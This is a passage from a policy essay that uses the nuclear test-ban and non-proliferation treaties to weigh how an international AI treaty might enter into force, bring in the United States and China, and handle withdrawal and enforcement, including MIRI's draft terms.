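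India called the rule unprecedented in multilateral practice, according to UNODA. It proposed that the treaty take effect after any 65 ratifications, as the ban on chemical weapons did (The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties*). The CTBT passed that number within about five years.

Carlson (2019) calls the formula the negotiators chose "exceptionally difficult," which seems right. But India's alternative also had a drawback, because the treaty would have bound Britain, France and Russia without binding the United States, China or India. Russia might not have ratified in 2000 on those terms. Even so, the members would have had an inspectorate, and each country outside would have had to defend its own absence instead of pointing to the other holdouts.

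Most of the nine now point to others. Johnson calls this "after you" politics. Officials in Beijing told her in 2012 that China would ratify once American ratification was certain. They had considered going first, but thought that American opponents would accept the concession and give nothing in return, and that China would lose its leverage. Indian officials saw no point in reopening the question until the United States and China had ratified, and Pakistan had long said it was waiting for India. Egypt, Iran and Israel may be linking their decisions to one another's.

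Rivals could ratify together, as Britain and France did in 1998. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, wants the United States, China and Russia to do this, according to AP. A joint ratification would remove the fear of going first, but the American president would still need 67 senators to vote for the treaty.

### The Senate vote of 1999

On October 13, 1999, the US Senate rejected the CTBT by 51 votes to 48, mostly along party lines. It was the first security treaty the Senate had rejected since the Treaty of Versailles, 80 years earlier. The main objections concerned verification and whether American warheads would stay reliable without testing, according to The News International's *CTBT the unfinished agenda*.

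The resolution included six safeguards, much like those of 1963, but this time they weren't enough. Kennedy could promise the military that testing would continue, whereas President Clinton was asking it to give up testing for good. Kennedy also had the Republican leader's support. The Senate held weeks of hearings on the PTBT in 1963, but gave the CTBT about 18 hours of floor debate in 1999.

Later administrations didn't try again. President Obama supported the CTBT but first pursued New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. To win Republican votes for New START, his administration reportedly promised $85 billion for the nuclear laboratories and related programs. Johnson points out that this left little to offer in return for votes on the CTBT, and that the loudest critics of New START voted against New START anyway.

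### Russia's revocation and the threats to test

In October 2023, during the war in Ukraine, President Putin said Russia could withdraw its ratification because the United States had never ratified. Parliament passed a law to do so that month, and Putin signed it on November 2. This raised the number of Annex 2 states that had not ratified from eight to nine. Russia kept its signature, so it was again in the same legal position as the United States, having signed the treaty but not ratified it.

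Two years later, the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing. As of early December 2026, neither country has conducted an announced test, but neither has withdrawn its threat. Floyd has gone to Moscow to urge the Russian foreign minister not to resume testing, and has met State Department officials. In October, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said that no state was openly violating the treaty and that Trump would face substantial opposition from Congress and the public if he tried to resume testing.

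### What a treaty does before it is in force

Russia and the United States have signed the treaty, so they still have a legal duty not to test unless they make clear that they no longer intend to join it. But no court is likely to enforce this duty.

No state has openly tested a nuclear weapon after signing the CTBT. That is impressive, but part of the reason is that countries that still wanted to test, such as India and Pakistan, didn't sign. The treaty's clearest effect is its monitoring network, which was built and paid for because states had signed. Any government that considers testing now knows that others will probably find out.

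Until the treaty is in force, nobody can demand an on-site inspection or an explanation of a suspicious event. Johnson suggests that the states that have ratified it could agree to apply it provisionally among themselves. They could then inspect one another, but the test sites that worry people most are in countries that haven't ratified.

An AI treaty could deal with this by letting some duties begin at signature. Countries might start registering chips and reporting incidents at once, while the limits on training would apply only after ratification. The inspectors would have some experience by the time the limits took effect.

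### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had a rule for entry into force that fell between those of the two test bans in strictness. It required ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and any 40 other states, and the treaty entered into force in 1970. France and China could stay out without blocking it, and both joined in 1992.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most members renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five nuclear powers to negotiate toward disarmament. The treaty now has 191 parties. Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 20 nuclear-armed countries by 1975. There are nine today. The treaty helped keep the number down, as did alliances and American pressure on allies.

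Critics have complained from the start that the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while forbidding them to everyone else. India refused to join for this reason. In 1995 the other members gave up their main source of leverage by agreeing to extend the treaty indefinitely, and the nuclear powers promised them a comprehensive test ban by 1996. The nuclear powers delivered the text of the test ban on time, but two of the five never ratified it and a third has withdrawn its ratification. In 2017, countries without nuclear weapons adopted a treaty that bans the weapons altogether, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

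An AI agreement that froze today's distribution of computing power would draw the same complaint, especially from developing countries with few chips. Those countries would want something in return, such as cheap access to approved models. The nuclear record suggests that such promises can bring in nearly every country, but that members will resent an agreement in which the powerful countries set no deadline for meeting their own obligations.

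### Leaving and getting caught

During the PTBT talks, Khrushchev saw no need for a withdrawal clause because he thought every sovereign state could leave a treaty anyway. Harriman insisted on one because he expected the Senate to demand it. The resulting clause allows a country to leave if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the CTBT use nearly the same words. The PTBT and the Non-Proliferation Treaty require three months' notice, and the CTBT requires six.

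North Korea's case shows how little such a clause can restrain a determined government. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1993, after the IAEA demanded a special inspection over suspected hidden plutonium, it announced that it would withdraw. It suspended the withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the withdrawal and claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice.

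North Korea tested its first bomb on October 9, 2006. Five days later, the Security Council unanimously imposed sanctions in Resolution 1718. The Council could do this even though North Korea said it had left the treaty, because the Council's powers come from the UN Charter. The Council tightened the sanctions after later tests, but North Korea tested five more times. The Council had divided by 2022, when Russia and China vetoed further sanctions. In 2024, Russia ended the work of the experts who monitored the existing ones.

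The sanctions on North Korea were quick and at first had the support of every permanent member of the Security Council. They failed mainly because North Korea already had the bomb and valued it more than trade. An AI agreement would have the same problem if penalties began only after a country had trained the forbidden model.

A great power can veto sanctions, so its violations call for a different response. The CTBT would let its members bring a grave case to the United Nations (Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*), but the violator could use its veto there. In 1963 Kennedy relied on a simpler threat, that the United States would resume atmospheric testing "forthwith" if the Soviet Union did. This kind of enforcement needs no court or vote. It works well when both sides prefer the treaty to a return to testing and the victim can catch up after a violation,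 but it is doubtful that a victim could catch up in AI.

### Two ratifications, ten or all

An Epoch AI survey of known AI supercomputers in 2025 found about 75 percent of their computing power in the United States and 15 percent in China. The survey was incomplete, but its figures are good enough for comparing some rules for an AI treaty. The comparison assumes that the remaining 10 percent is in other countries, and that the eight most important of them have 7 of those 10 percentage points.

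| The treaty enters into force when these ratify | Compute covered at that point | Who could block it | Who could escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and China | 90 percent | Either of them | Every other country |
| Any ten states | From almost none to 97 percent | No single state | Any state that stays out, even the United States |
| Ten named states, including the United States and China | 97 percent | Any of the ten | Countries with the last 3 percent |
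| All states with advanced chips | 100 percent | Any of them, however few chips it has | Nobody afterwards, but everybody until then |

Each additional required ratification makes failure more likely. Suppose every country on a list has a 90 percent chance of ratifying within five years, and that these chances are independent. The probability that all of them ratify is 81 percent for two countries (0.9²), 35 percent for ten and 1 percent for 44. Even if each country were 99 percent likely to ratify, all 44 would do so only 64 percent of the time. In practice the chances aren't independent, because governments watch one another. If the United States ratified or refused, several others might do the same.

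The two-country rule is the easiest to satisfy, but the 10 percent of frontier chips it leaves out matters more than the percentage suggests. By Epoch AI's count, that would be about two million chips, twenty times as many as the three-day training run in the earlier example needed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the danger from hidden chips depends on how many there are, not on their share of the total. They estimate that if only the United States and China halted, the next closest country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

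The share outside could also grow, because companies can move. Chinese developers already get about a fifth of their computing power from data centers abroad, many of them in Southeast Asia, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia are among the world's eight largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies (ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*). A two-country treaty would therefore have to cover American and Chinese companies wherever they rent chips, and restrict chip sales to countries that stay out.

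Under a rule the United States issued on November 16, 2026, suppliers need a license to sell chips to any foreign data center that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. A treaty could use the same kind of license requirement, but this would also need the cooperation of chip-making countries such as Taiwan and South Korea.

The best formula for putting the treaty into force is probably a version of the one in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. The AI treaty would take effect once the United States, China and any eight other countries had ratified it. This would prevent any small country from blocking the treaty while still requiring the two countries that matter most to ratify it. The chip-making countries could join early in exchange for a say in the rules.

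### Would the leader agree to stop?

The hardest objection to an AI treaty is that the leader in AI may expect a permanent advantage and so have no reason to sign, whereas nuclear rivals could accept parity.

The nuclear half of this argument needs correcting, because the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1963. Kennedy could accept a test ban because more testing would not have let either side escape retaliation. By then the American lead gave it little advantage, and neither side expected testing to make that lead decisive.

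AI leaders have more reason to hope they can keep their lead. In *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, the historian Chris Miller argues that a shortage of advanced chips keeps Chinese companies from catching up, and that a new American rule will make the shortage worse. If AI soon does most AI research, even a short lead might grow quickly.

There is also evidence that leads don't last. ChinaTalk estimates that China is only six to seven months behind the United States, and that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers couldn't follow the Americans. They learn from American models and methods, so an American slowdown would also slow them. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down somewhat and probably keep its lead. The leader would then give up less by holding back, but the case for a treaty would also be weaker, since the United States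 could act alone.

The main reply to the objection is that a leader who loses control of its AI loses along with everyone else. An invented example shows when this reply succeeds. Suppose that, as in the earlier two-state example, holding back under an agreement is worth 3 to the leader and winning the race is worth 10. If the leader races, it loses control with probability *c*, and that costs it *L*. Racing is then worth

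10(1 − *c*) − *Lc*,

and the agreement is better when *c* is greater than 7/(10 + *L*).

| Cost of losing control, *L* | Probability above which the agreement is better |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70 percent |
| 25 | 20 percent |
| 90 | 7 percent |

Many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent, according to Scher and colleagues. That is enough to favor an agreement if a government treats losing control as nine times as bad as winning is good, but not if it treats it as two and a half times as bad. The example also assumes that the agreement holds and removes the danger. If cheating is likely, the agreement is worth less than 3 and the thresholds rise.

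So the reply can succeed if leaders believe in the danger, but it doesn't prove that a treaty is the right remedy. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI researchers, argues for the danger much more fully than it argues that a treaty is the best way to avoid catastrophe or that governments must adopt one now.

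Some officials accept part of the premise. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has named runaway AI as one of two main risks the American and Chinese leaders should discuss (Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*). But a government can worry about runaway AI and still think its own companies will avoid it. For now, the objection seems strong enough to rule out a permanent ban, but much weaker against temporary limits that leave the front-runner ahead.

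### What could bring China in

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to use the threat of throttling Chinese AI to get a deal in which both countries slow down. The deal would then look better to China, because the alternative would be falling further behind.

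The November rule came six weeks after the article and gives an idea of how strong such a threat could be, because losing the chips rented abroad would hurt China. ChinaTalk estimates that these chips supply a third of the computing power China can use for its most advanced models, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s.

A threat produces a deal only if the other side believes that agreeing will end the threat. If Washington restricts Chinese access to chips whatever China does, the restrictions give China no reason to agree. American officials have mostly defended chip controls as a way to stay ahead, so Beijing has some reason to expect them to continue. China can also retaliate. According to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*, it did so effectively in the 2025 trade war, and Trump backed down. The better the controls work, the less some Americans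 will want a deal.

Where threats don't work, the United States could offer China more chips for approved uses as inspectors gained access to Chinese data centers, and stop deliveries if access ended. Both governments would then lose something by breaking the agreement, and each would have to trust the other for only a few months at a time.

Some doubt that any inducement would be enough. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* rates China's willingness to make and keep strong commitments on AI safety as low. The nuclear precedent may also put Chinese officials off. The Townhall article reports that when its author mentioned American-Soviet nuclear coordination at a meeting in Beijing, a Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*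 (2026) is more hopeful and recommends starting with shared definitions of urgent safety concerns. This would test China's willingness with little risk.

### The terms in MIRI's draft

Both published versions of MIRI's proposed agreement would penalize countries that stay out. Only members could own or operate large groups of AI chips, and the agreement would normally forbid exports of chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. Members would get access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offers its members peaceful nuclear technology, but its penalty for refusing to join is much milder.

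The versions differ most in who is in charge. The earlier draft treaty from MIRI has a council of 15, with the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected countries, and most decisions take a simple majority. In the later version, by Scher and colleagues, the council starts with only the United States and China and decides by consensus. That is more realistic about power, but surprise inspections also need consensus, so each country could veto an inspection of its own data centers. Both countries would have their own intelligence and full access to the monitoring data, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

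The draft treaty covers chips in detail but has no article on entry into force. This is a serious gap, because the choice among the rules compared above would largely decide whether the treaty ever took effect.

A country suspected of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could take "protective actions" against anyone close to building superintelligence, including countries that never joined. These would range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centers. They would have to be necessary and proportionate, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

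Non-members would have made no such promise. The UN Charter allows force in self-defense against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval, and few governments would accept that training a model is an armed attack. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025 as a precedent, but they acknowledge that a precedent shows only that governments can take such a step, not that it will work. The strikes didn't settle the dispute over Iran's nuclear program. A strike against the United States or China could start a nuclear war, so the threat is credible mainly against weaker countries.

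MIRI's withdrawal terms directly address the North Korean case. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, so that it couldn't leave with the means of building superintelligence. But a government that wanted to race would be unlikely to cooperate, and it would have a year to use the chips it was supposed to give up.

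Scher and colleagues therefore mention a further option, in which the United States and China could install switches in each other's data centers that would let either country permanently shut down the other's chips. This would make cheating and sudden withdrawal much less attractive, but it would also require each government to give its main rival the power to wreck a large part of its economy, and to trust that no hacker could reach the switches.
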